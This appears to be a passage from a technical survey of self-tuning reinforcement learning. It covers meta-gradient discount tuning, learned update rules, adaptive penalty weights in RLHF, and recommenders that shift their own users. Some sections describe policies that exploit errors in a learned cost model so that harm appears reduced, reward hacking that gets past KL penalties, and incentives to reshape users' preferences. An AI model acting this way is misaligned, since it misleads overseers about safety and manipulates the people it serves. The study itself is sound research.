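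The median Atari score rose from 243% for IMPALA to 364% for STACX. Part of that gain came from the auxiliary policies, which helped even with fixed settings. The score improved as the program tuned more settings. On a set of simulated robot tasks scored out of 1,000, the mean rose from 217 to 389. Zahavy and colleagues observed that the settings changed and that the scores were higher, and they present the connection between the two as an inference.

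One variant of the agent let the outer loop break a condition that guarantees convergence. IMPALA's learner often works with experience from a slightly older policy, and a correction formula reweights this experience. Zahavy and colleagues made two coefficients in the formula tunable and proved that the value estimates converge if the first is at least as large as the second. The main version uses one number for both, so the condition always holds. In the variant, the outer loop tuned the two separately. It met the condition 91.2% of the time without being told to, but convergence was no longer guaranteed. The median score was 353%, 11 points below the main version's. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the loss of guaranteed convergence may explain the lower score, but a gap of that size over three runs per game is weak evidence.

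The fixed outer settings still mattered. Lowering the outer γ′ reduced STACX's performance in two games, James Bond and Chopper Command, though by less than it reduced IMPALA's. All the tuning in STACX aims to improve a fixed score, whereas a constraint multiplier is a penalty weight that rises when a cost exceeds a fixed limit.

### Targets from the learner's own future

This kind of meta-gradient measures a setting's effect after one update, or at most a few, so it misses benefits that appear later. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by having the program generate its own target. After the usual update, the program keeps learning for several more steps under its current settings, then takes a final step under the fixed outer loss. The resulting policy is the target, and the outer loop adjusts η so that the original update would have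 brought the policy closer to it.

Flennerhag and colleagues kept STACX's inner updates and changed only the outer objective. The median score rose from about 350% in their own run of STACX to about 500%. It reached 520% when the critic also had to match its target, and about 610% with targets four steps ahead. They attribute about 30% of the gain to longer foresight and the rest to better-scaled steps and to comparing policies by behaviour instead of parameters.

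The program now produces much of the signal that tunes it, and the last step, which uses the fixed loss, ties that signal to reward. When Flennerhag and colleagues left out that step and built the target entirely from the tuned rule, learning could degenerate. They conclude that "some grounding is necessary".

A small test also exposed a weakness in fixed outer objectives. The program collected items in a grid, some worth +1 and others −1, and the two values swapped every 100,000 steps. It tuned the weight on its bonus for unpredictable play. With the ordinary meta-gradient and no such bonus in the outer objective, the program became too greedy and failed. Exploring reduces reward now and increases it only after the next swap, which is beyond the outer loop's short horizon. The bootstrapped version also had no such bonus in its final step, but it still learned a schedule for the weight that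 beat the best fixed value.

### The leaking critic

All of these methods depend on a reference γ′ that the program cannot change. In *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022) found that the tuned γ still affected the outer objective through the critic.

The outer objective has to judge an action by its whole future, most of which has not happened yet. It therefore adds an estimate to the reward r:

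r + γ′V(s′), where V(s′) is the value of the next situation under γ′.

Estimating the value under γ′ requires a critic trained with γ′, but the inner loop had trained the program's only critic with γ. So the calculation used the fixed γ′ for the first step and the tuned γ for all later steps.

Suppose the program must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.1 that arrives 100 steps after the next situation. At γ′ = 1, the delayed reward is worth its full 1.1, so it is the better choice. But a critic trained at γ = 0.95 estimates its value as 1.1 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0065. The immediate reward therefore scores about 150 times higher under the outer objective.

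This error sustains itself. Raising γ would make the policy more likely to wait for the larger reward, but the outer objective scores waiting as a mistake. The meta-gradient therefore lowers γ, which makes the critic value the delayed reward even less. Even at γ = 0.99, the critic values that reward at only 0.40. In this example, γ has to exceed 0.999 before the critic ranks the two choices correctly and the meta-gradient starts to raise γ.

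Bonnet and colleagues tested the effect in the Discounting Chain, a small environment where the first action's consequences arrive much later. They started γ at 0.95, kept it between 0.9 and 1.0, and set γ′ to 1. Over ten random seeds, both the ordinary and the bootstrapped agents failed to raise γ and settled on the short-sighted policy.

The environment in these runs is simple enough to calculate the true value of every situation, and Bonnet and colleagues used those values, discounted by γ, as the critic. The critic's values were exact for γ but wrong for γ′, so more data or a larger network would not have helped.

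The second environment, Snake, gave a milder result. The program steers a snake around a six-by-six grid, eating apples and avoiding its own lengthening body, which requires planning ahead. Here γ started at 0.8 and the program had to learn its value estimates. Over ten seeds, both the standard agent and a corrected one reached the maximum return, but the corrected agent raised γ faster and learned sooner.

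The leak can therefore ruin learning or merely slow it down. The difference may be partly due to λ′. In the Chain runs λ′ was 0, so the outer objective used the critic's estimate for everything after the first reward. In Snake λ′ was 1, so the outer objective used the real rewards from each five-step stretch of play and the critic's estimate only for what came after. Apples probably also arrive soon enough for a short-sighted critic to register them. Bonnet and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

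They also chose low starting values to make the effect easier to see. STACX starts with γ at 0.99 and γ′ at 0.995. At those values, a critic trained with γ weights a reward 100 steps away by 0.37 instead of the correct 0.61. This error is far smaller than in the Chain, and it disappears if γ reaches γ′, as the main policy's γ did in STACX. This would explain how self-tuning could set records on Atari despite the fault. Bonnet and colleagues note that the bootstrapped agent still scores below humans on Bowling, Solaris and Skiing, where rewards come late. They suggest that the leak may contribute, but they did not run those games.

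### A second critic with a fixed discount

The repair is to give the critic network a second output, or head, which learns the value under γ′. The head trains on the usual difference between successive estimates:

(V(s) − (r + γ′V(s′)))².

The outer objective uses this head, and the inner loop keeps the original one. Bonnet and colleagues block the new head's gradients from reaching the layers that the two heads share, so the original critic learns exactly as before. This adds little computation. With this change, both kinds of agent raised γ in the Discounting Chain and found the best policy.

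A more obvious repair, subtracting the average advantage from each batch, fails. The outer objective uses advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average, so they should average zero. With the wrong critic, they don't. Bonnet and colleagues tried the subtraction on one seed in each environment. The advantages then averaged zero, but the meta-gradient was still biased. Hiding this symptom would have made the fault harder to find.

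Xu and colleagues' extra input lets the critic adjust to a changing γ, but that isn't enough by itself either, because the outer objective requires the value under γ′.

*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) analyses two sampling errors that are also different from the leak. The first arises because the outer objective is a curved function of a noisy update. If an update is 0 or 2 with equal chance, the square of its average is 1, but the average of its squares is 2. Liu and colleagues show that this bias shrinks as the program collects more samples per update. The second error comes from the way standard software estimates second derivatives. The critic would still leak with unlimited samples and perfect derivatives.

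Although γ′ was fixed, the program still influenced its outer signal, because γ shaped the critic and the critic supplied most of that signal. The program was therefore tuning γ against a measure it had largely produced itself, and that measure was wrong.

This failure came from an estimation error that the loop could not correct. It did not involve intent, or even reward hacking. With positive rewards, a higher γ makes every estimate of future reward larger, so γ would have risen if the loop had been exploiting the critic to get a better score. Instead, γ fell, and the agent ended up with less reward by any measure that includes future rewards.

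### Learned update rules

Xu and colleagues suggested that the same method could tune the learning rule itself. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had a program discover a complete update rule, including its own form of bootstrapping. They trained the rule only on toy environments, but it performed reasonably well on Atari games.

DeepMind published a much larger version in *Nature* in 2025, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe in *disco rl*. A neural network called the meta-network replaces the equations of the loss function. Its inputs include the rewards and the agent's own predictions, some of which have no preassigned meaning. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so the learning rule is random at first. Hundreds of agents then learn in parallel under this one rule, each in its own environment. The outer loop estimates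 how well they perform and adjusts the meta-network along the meta-gradient. Here η consists of all the meta-network's parameters instead of one or two numbers.

The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games and tested it on two other families of games without further tuning. They then added those families to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more environments: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that performance improved with the number and variety of training environments. The unlabelled predictions carried information about events moderately far ahead, such as large rewards.

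Self-tuning stops once the rule has been discovered. DeepMind released the parameters of Disco103, and anyone who trains an agent with them uses a fixed rule. An error in the outer objective could still have shaped that rule during discovery, but the new agent's experience can't make the rule worse. A discovered rule is therefore easier to test than a γ that changes throughout training, but it is harder to inspect. An engineer who sees γ fall to 0.9 knows that the agent has become short-sighted, but can't spot a problem as easily from any single number in a meta-network.

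Researchers can now also find such rules without meta-gradients. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in which a language model proposes executable programs. Each program defines its own loss function, while the policy network, optimiser and training loop stay the same. A person can read the winning program, which is an advantage over a meta-network. Good comparisons are scarce, however. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, set out to compare the approaches because, they wrote, hardly anyone had done so.

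The training environments also limit what a discovered rule can handle. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 with a standard hand-designed method and a learned step-size rule on cooperative tasks where the agent's partner is also learning. Each update to the agent changes what the partner experiences, and the partner's next update changes the data the agent learns from. An Atari game has no such feedback, because its rules stay the same however the player changes.

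## Reward weights tuned against a fixed limit

Engineers often use a much simpler method than the meta-gradient to let a reward weight change during training. They set a limit on something unwanted, such as energy use or harmful replies, and include a penalty for it in the reward. The penalty's weight rises while the measured amount is over the limit and falls while it is under. Like the two-weight chatbot, this system changes its own reward formula as it trains, but the weight does not just move in whatever direction raises the score.

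### The dual update

Let r be the policy's average reward, c its average cost and d the limit. The designers want the highest r that keeps c at or below d. The usual method turns the limit into a penalty, which gives a formula called the Lagrangian:

L = r − λ(c − d), with λ ≥ 0.

(In the last section, λ stood for the bootstrapping parameter.) The inner loop changes θ to raise L, while the outer loop changes λ to lower it. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(c − d), so a downhill step of size β gives the dual update:

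λ ← max(0, λ + β(c − d)).

Suppose the penalty weight λ is 1.0, the step size β is 2, the cost c is 0.25 and the limit is 0.10. The cost exceeds the limit by 0.15, so λ rises to 1.0 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.3. If the system instead adjusts λ to raise its own total reward, r − λc, the slope with respect to λ is −c, or −0.25, so λ falls to 1.0 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The total reward rises by 0.125 although the behaviour hasn't changed.

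The signs differ because the dual update lowers the policy's total reward by increasing the penalty on whatever the policy does too much of. An update that raises the system's own total reduces that penalty.

To see where each rule leads, suppose a policy with cost c earns a reward of 2c − 2c², and the policy converges fully between updates. Its cost is then c = (2 − λ)/4, or zero if λ is above 2.

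| Updates so far | λ under the dual update | Cost | λ when the system raises its own total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.175 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.138 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.525 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.5 |

The dual update approaches λ = 1.6, the penalty weight at which the policy chooses a cost of exactly 0.10. The designers don't need to know this weight in advance. The other rule removes the penalty after two updates, leaving the cost at five times the limit.

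### Entropy in soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards a program for doing its task and for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. The temperature, α, is the weight on entropy. A badly chosen temperature can ruin performance. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) explains that the right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the program improves.

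They therefore fixed a minimum average entropy, H̄, and let the temperature follow the actual entropy H:

α ← α + β(H̄ − H).

If the program becomes too predictable, α rises. The limit applies to the average over situations, so the program can act almost deterministically where one action is clearly best and more randomly elsewhere.

People still have to choose H̄. A common rule of thumb sets it to minus the number of quantities the program controls. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), a program for an underwater vehicle sets 18 such quantities and has a target of −18. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. A value of −1 is the entropy of a number drawn evenly from a range about 0.37 wide.)

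Haarnoja and colleagues compared the automatic temperature with one tuned by hand for each simulated task. They ran each version five times and report that the automatic one worked well on every task, which in effect removed the need for manual tuning. They also trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in about two hours, and it could then walk over slopes, wooden blocks and steps. They describe no comparison with a fixed temperature on the robot, so that result is little evidence of how well the automatic tuning works.

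The theory behind the method assumes that the program solves each subproblem exactly. In practice, the program takes one gradient step on the policy and one on α. Such shortcuts provably converge under certain convexity conditions, but neural networks don't meet them. Haarnoja and colleagues report only that they found the method to work despite this.

### Distance from an earlier policy

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that limits how far a policy moves in one update. One version penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a policy goes from choosing evenly between two actions to choosing one of them 80% of the time, the divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.19.

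*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) gives a crude rule for the penalty weight, which doubles if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. The starting weight hardly matters, because the rule soon corrects it. The version with this penalty performed worse than one that clips large changes, but *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses the rule, keeping the weight between 0.01 and 5.

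Researchers who train language models often use a gentler rule. With a fixed penalty weight, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that training runs differing only in their random seed could end at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. So in some experiments the weight followed the error

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

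and the update was λ ← λ(1 + Ke). *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally sets K to 0.2, so that one update changes the weight by at most 4%.

The 2017 rule measures distance from the policy just before the update, so many small permitted moves can still add up to a large one. The 2019 rule limits the total change because it measures distance from the model before reinforcement learning. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, point out that the 2019 weight changes as a Lagrange multiplier (the λ in the Lagrangian) would. The slope used in the dual update is exactly the amount by which the divergence exceeds its target.

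### Several reward models at once

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model trains against a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), real quality often starts to fall while the reward model's score is still rising. Moskovitz and colleagues called the score at which quality starts to fall the "proxy point" and used these points as limits.

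Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real reply. The other measured whether the line had the same intent as the real reply, such as asking a question. To evaluate the lines without human judges, they averaged six other measures of wording and variety. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of reward values differed from the values at which the average peaked in the separate runs. They estimated the best pair by fitting a surface to all the runs, and set the targets at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

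Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while holding each reward at its target. The weight on a reward rises while that reward is below its target and falls while it is above. The weight can become negative, which penalizes the model for scoring even higher. This method shifts weight to whichever component is lagging, whereas the two-weight chatbot shifted it to the component that was already high.

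Over five runs, this method ended with a better evaluation score than PPO with fixed weights, although both used ten preliminary runs for tuning. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. A variant with minimums instead of exact targets let the intent reward climb past its proxy point and finished with a slightly lower evaluation score. Lowering the targets by 10% made the score rise faster at first but level off at a lower value, while raising them by 10% made the model overshoot the useful range and get worse.

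So the method needs fairly accurate limits, and finding them requires access to the evaluation score. Moskovitz and colleagues chose that score so that overoptimisation would appear, not to model human preferences.

They also tried a search routine that adjusts the targets within a single run according to the evaluation score, which saved a lot of computation. But the limits are then no longer fixed, and training can exploit the evaluation score as one more proxy. The risk was probably small here because the routine had time to try only a limited number of targets.

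Other researchers use the dual update to keep a chatbot helpful without letting it become harmful. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then alternates between updating the chatbot and updating λ. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a chatbot on r − λc as a test case. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), λ rose while the cost was above its limit and fell once the cost dropped below it. That run needed only 20 training steps because it began from a model already trained with a fixed λ of 2. A looser limit made the answers more helpful but less harmless, and the researchers chose a limit of 1.495 as a good compromise. They no longer had to pick the final weight, but they still had to pick the limit, on a scale that means little outside the cost model.

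### How the loop fails

The dual update can oscillate. In the worked example, λ moves smoothly towards 1.6 when β = 2. When β = 8, λ soon alternates between 1.4 and 1.8, and the cost alternates between 0.15 and 0.05. The average cost is exactly 0.10, but every second version of the policy breaks the limit. Moskovitz and colleagues describe this as a weakness of the method, which guarantees at best that the averages converge. People use the final policy, which can break the limit even when the average meets it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to make the final policy itself converge, using updates that extrapolate from recent gradients.

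Small updates make a penalty weight slow to respond. At 4% per update, the weight needs 18 updates to double, and the model may be well past its limit by then. Moskovitz and colleagues had to remove most of the momentum from their updates (momentum carries past steps forward) because it kept weights high for too long after the model had met its targets. Early in training, inaccurate value estimates also made the model appear to meet a constraint that it was breaking, or the reverse, so they replaced those estimates with the rewards the model went on to collect.

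*Pixelis* (2026), on a model that reasons about images, borrows a remedy from control engineering. Its penalty weight depends on the current error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. Both the weight and the running sum are capped. The paper reports that this weight settles faster and overshoots less than one based on the current error alone, though only as a remark in its implementation notes.

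Those caps matter when no policy can meet the limit. Suppose the cost in the worked example can't go below 0.12. Then λ rises by at least 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 at every update and passes 40 within a thousand updates, by which time the task reward has little influence on training. The autopilot's gain drifted upward in the same way in a steady gust. A ceiling on λ stops the drift, but the policy still breaks the limit. The automatic search for targets often wasted most of its run on impossible ones, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score, until Moskovitz and colleagues capped the time for each attempt.

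*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive weight with a fixed λ and applies the penalty only to the part of the cost above the limit. In the worked example, any fixed λ above 1.6 would then hold the cost at exactly 0.10, and λ could neither drift nor oscillate. But the designers have to guess a large enough weight, which the dual update was meant to avoid.

A policy that has learned to exploit errors in the cost model is harder to detect. At λ = 1.6, lowering the measured harm by 0.1 adds 0.16 to the reward, whether the answers have become safer or the cost model has made a mistake. A higher λ increases the reward for both. Once the policy finds such mistakes, the measured cost drops below the limit and λ falls, so the training curves look the same as if the answers had become safer. The harmlessness scores in the primal-dual DPO experiment also came from a learned cost model,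 so answers that exploited its errors would have counted as harmless.

Entropy and KL divergence are safer in this respect, because software calculates them directly from the policy's own probabilities. But they measure only the policy's randomness and its distance from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that a KL penalty alone has proved inadequate against reward hacking. A model can stay fairly near its starting point and still find answers that the reward model overrates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends testing the finished system against human judgments not used in training, and with adversarial prompts.

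### Learned rewards with an outside judge

A reward formula can also change in the policy's favour without the chatbot's problem, if the reward that guides the change lies outside the formula. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, gave a game-playing program an extra reward on top of the game's score. A neural network with parameters η produces this intrinsic reward, which always lies between −1 and 1. Each round has two steps:

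1. The program updates its policy to earn more of the score and the intrinsic reward combined.
2. It moves η along the meta-gradient, with the score alone as the outer objective.

Giving high rewards for everything doesn't improve a network's result in the second step unless the program plays better. Zheng and colleagues also gave the second step its own critic, trained only on the game's score. This avoids the leak that Bonnet and colleagues later found in the self-tuned discount factor.

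The program with intrinsic rewards beat the same program without them on all 15 Atari games, and by more than 10% on nine. Part of that margin may come from tuning, because Zheng and colleagues tried several values of two settings for the new program and plotted the best results, but left the ordinary program at its defaults. They did not tune the settings for each task in their tests on five simulated robots, where the reward arrived only every 20 steps. The intrinsic reward helped on four robots and hurt on the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant. On three of the five, the program did about as well when it trained on the intrinsic reward alone, so the network had evidently learned much of what the task required.

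Wang, Ye and Liu (2019), in *Beyond Exponentially Discounted Sum*, applied the same structure to the return. Their network reads a whole stretch of play and gives each future reward its own weight, in place of the fixed powers of γ. It computes the weights with the softmax formula, as the two-weight chatbot did. They judge the network by the ordinary discounted return of the updated policy, which the weights can't change directly. If they judged it by the weighted total, it would put all the weight on the largest reward.

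When the program hardly ever earns the external reward, the second step gets almost no signal, and η barely changes. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) therefore combines a learned intrinsic reward with an exploration bonus to make the program more likely to find the external reward.

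## Tuning a learning rate in a system that changes its own data

The readers of a news site can change in response to what a program does, unlike the rules of an Atari game. Suppose engineers measure a news recommender by how often it predicts the next click. It can score higher by predicting better, or by ending up with readers whose clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's input data caused by its own behaviour.

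Such a shift can affect who uses the site or what a given reader wants to click. It can be desirable, as when a good collision alarm changes its own data by making collisions rarer. But the recommender's designers wanted better predictions for the readers they had, and their accuracy measure can also improve because the readers or their interests have changed.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

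Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. They call it *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

If some readers are harder to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive them away. Training only on the current click doesn't expose this incentive, because it doesn't connect today's article with next month's audience. An outer loop that compares whole recommenders after a period of use can expose it. Even then, the recommender may not act on it, perhaps because it has too little data or because it can gain more easily by improving its predictions.

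Hiding an incentive from a recommender is weaker than forbidding the behaviour, since the recommender may still change readers' views by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping readers' preferences fixed, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments. Engineers often hide incentives without knowing it, for example by training on old data. A change to the training method can then reveal the incentive to the system, even if the performance measure stays the same.

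### A game against one's past self

To test for this, Krueger and colleagues built a very small game based on the prisoner's dilemma. On each step the learner cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0.

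The learner's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with γ = 0, so only the current reward counts. It should learn to defect, which passes this test. Cooperating means giving up reward now for a better situation later, which is the behaviour the designers wanted to rule out.

### Adding an outer loop

The main outer loop was population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced as a way to tune hyperparameters within a single training run. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, many learners train in parallel, and the following cycle repeats:

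1. Each learner trains for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. The outer loop scores every learner.
3. Copies of the best-scoring fifth replace the worst-scoring fifth.
4. The outer loop makes small random changes to the hyperparameters.

The score in the second step can differ from the quantity the learners train on. Jaderberg and colleagues present this as an advantage because engineers can select directly for what they care about, such as a standard measure of translation quality. They also call the method "inherently greedy".

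In the game, the hyperparameter was the learning rate, and the score was the reward on the last step of the interval. The learners almost never cooperated without an outer loop but often did with one, although the rewards and γ were the same. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Frequent cooperation, which counts as failure here, required a large enough population and a short enough interval. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy them before ordinary training pushes them back towards defecting.

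The learning rate probably contributed little to this result, because it sets how fast the probability of defecting changes but not the direction. The third step copies the behaviour parameters along with the hyperparameters, so a tendency to cooperate passes directly from one learner to another. Krueger and colleagues note that this gives population-based training more control than most tuning methods. Their experiments don't isolate an outer loop that can change only the learning rate, so they are weak evidence against automatic learning-rate tuning and much better evidence about repeated selection among trained copies.

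### Why an interval of one step is enough

Population-based training produced cooperation even at an interval of 1, when each score covers a single reward. This counts against the obvious explanation for the cooperation, that the outer loop optimizes over a longer horizon than the learner does.

Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p on every step. Its average reward is p − p/2 − 1/2, or (p − 1)/2. This is −0.05 for a learner that cooperates 90% of the time and −0.45 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. The outer loop compares whole learners, and each learner's previous action came from nearly the same policy as its current one, so a single reward already reflects the benefit of having cooperated before.

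Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. There is no inner loop, and after each step the top scorer overwrites the bottom one. Continuing their example with the rewards above, and breaking ties arbitrarily, gives:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
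| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |

From step 6 onwards, everyone cooperates again. Krueger and colleagues stop at the second step and describe the pattern as a repeating cycle, but under their own reward table defectors do worse than that, because a defector gains only once and its past defection then lowers its reward.

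They also replaced population-based training in the outer loop with a second REINFORCE learner. It adjusted the parameters to raise total reward over the interval and produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. REINFORCE credits the actions inside the interval. When the interval is one step, the previous action lies outside it, so defecting looks half a point better. Over ten steps from the same starting point, constant cooperation earns four points more than constant defection, because nearly all the reward lost by defecting now falls inside the interval.

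The correlation between past and present actions can cause failure even without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. With γ = 0 and a random action on 10% of steps, it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. While the learner is mostly cooperating, the rewards it records for cooperating are mostly 0. If it switches to defecting for a while, the rewards it records for defecting become mostly −1/2, and it switches back. To get this result, Krueger and colleagues started the learner after a cooperative step and gave it one invented memory of being punished for defecting. Without a setup of this kind, it always learned to defect.

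### A prediction task with the same trap

In a second test, the learner only predicts two targets, y₁ and y₂, without taking actions or receiving inputs. y₂ always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. y₁ also has mean 0, but its variance is σ² in one hidden state and zero in the other. The system enters the zero-variance state whenever the learner's last prediction for y₂ was above 0.5.

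The best prediction on any single step is 0 for both targets. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes σ² from the error on the next step, so it lowers the total error in the long run if σ² is above 0.25. An ordinary learner trained by gradient descent passed this test, while large populations with an outer loop often failed. The test is closer to the recommender's situation because the learner only makes predictions.

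### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. Readers of the same type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. Their interest in that type of article also rises slightly.

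In each of 20 trials, 20 recommenders started with separate but identical audiences. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the network weights of the most accurate recommenders over those of the least accurate. It didn't tune any hyperparameters. The comparison runs used the same random seeds but didn't copy weights.

With copying, accuracy improved faster. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and those interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, the whole audience was typically a single type of reader.

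A more accurate recommender might change its readers more just because it shows them articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with the outer loop caused less shift than those without it when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. But a narrower audience is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift, and comparing recommenders at equal accuracy can't fully separate the shift's causes.

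The results held across a range of settings, as long as the starting audience was roughly even and readers came and went faster than their interests changed. But the designers acknowledge that they wrote the shift into the simulation, which they call "an extremely crude representation of reality", so it can't show that real recommenders change their readers. If they do, the results give a reason to expect that the training method affects how much readers change, even when the performance measure stays the same.

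### Swapping the learners around

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel copies of the environment, and each moves to the next copy after every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the learner that enters that copy next. Under population-based training, this also hurts the cooperator because it raises its rivals' scores.

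Swapping brought cooperation in the game close to the level without an outer loop, and it also worked in the prediction task and with Q-learning. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

On the simulated news site, the method had no significant effect on the shift under population-based training, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning worse. The audiences drift apart over time, so a recommender that suits one no longer suits the next. A real platform would also violate the method's assumption that the copies don't influence each other, because people in different groups talk and share articles.

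### Forecasts that change the outcome

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

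An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows what retraining does. Suppose a site displays an article more prominently when it expects more clicks, so that the true chance of a click is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A model trained on data from a period of 50% forecasts learns to predict 70%. Once it is in use, the real rate becomes 74%. Engineers retrain it to predict 74%, the rate becomes 74.8%, and so on towards 75%, where forecast and outcome agree and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. They prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is well enough behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. Without those conditions, it may never settle.

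A forecast of 83.3% has a smaller expected squared error than the stable forecast of 75% (0.183 compared with 0.188). It raises the real rate to only 76.7%, so it is wrong by almost seven points, but an event with a 76.7% chance is less uncertain than one with a 75% chance, and this outweighs the added error.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, split the change in error into learning, which reduces the error on the current data, and steering, which moves the data to where errors are smaller. Going from 75% to 83.3% raises the error on the current data by 0.007, but the shift in the data lowers the error by 0.011.

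This helps explain the result on the simulated news site. Ordinary retraining fits each model to data the previous model produced, so it responds only to the first part and stops at 75%. An outer loop deploys several models and keeps the one with the lowest error afterwards, so it selects on both parts, which favours 83.3%.

Good calibration doesn't rule out influence either. The stable forecast of 75% is exactly right, although it has raised the click rate five points above what a forecast of 50% would have produced. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict calibration tests, but adds that such predictions are not always desirable.

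Sometimes a prediction is meant to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it, which makes the prediction wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, warns against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under a new name. In the click example, the error is measured correctly throughout, but the readers' behaviour changes.

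### Evidence from real platforms

How much a platform can steer depends on its power over users. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account, a firm with no such power can only fit its model to existing conditions. *Performative Power* (2022) derives a minimum estimate of this power from earlier research on search advertising. In that research, moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per viewing to a base rate of 0.0233, an increase of 21%. That is a large effect on what people click at the time, but it doesn't show whether their interests change afterwards, as the simulated readers' did.

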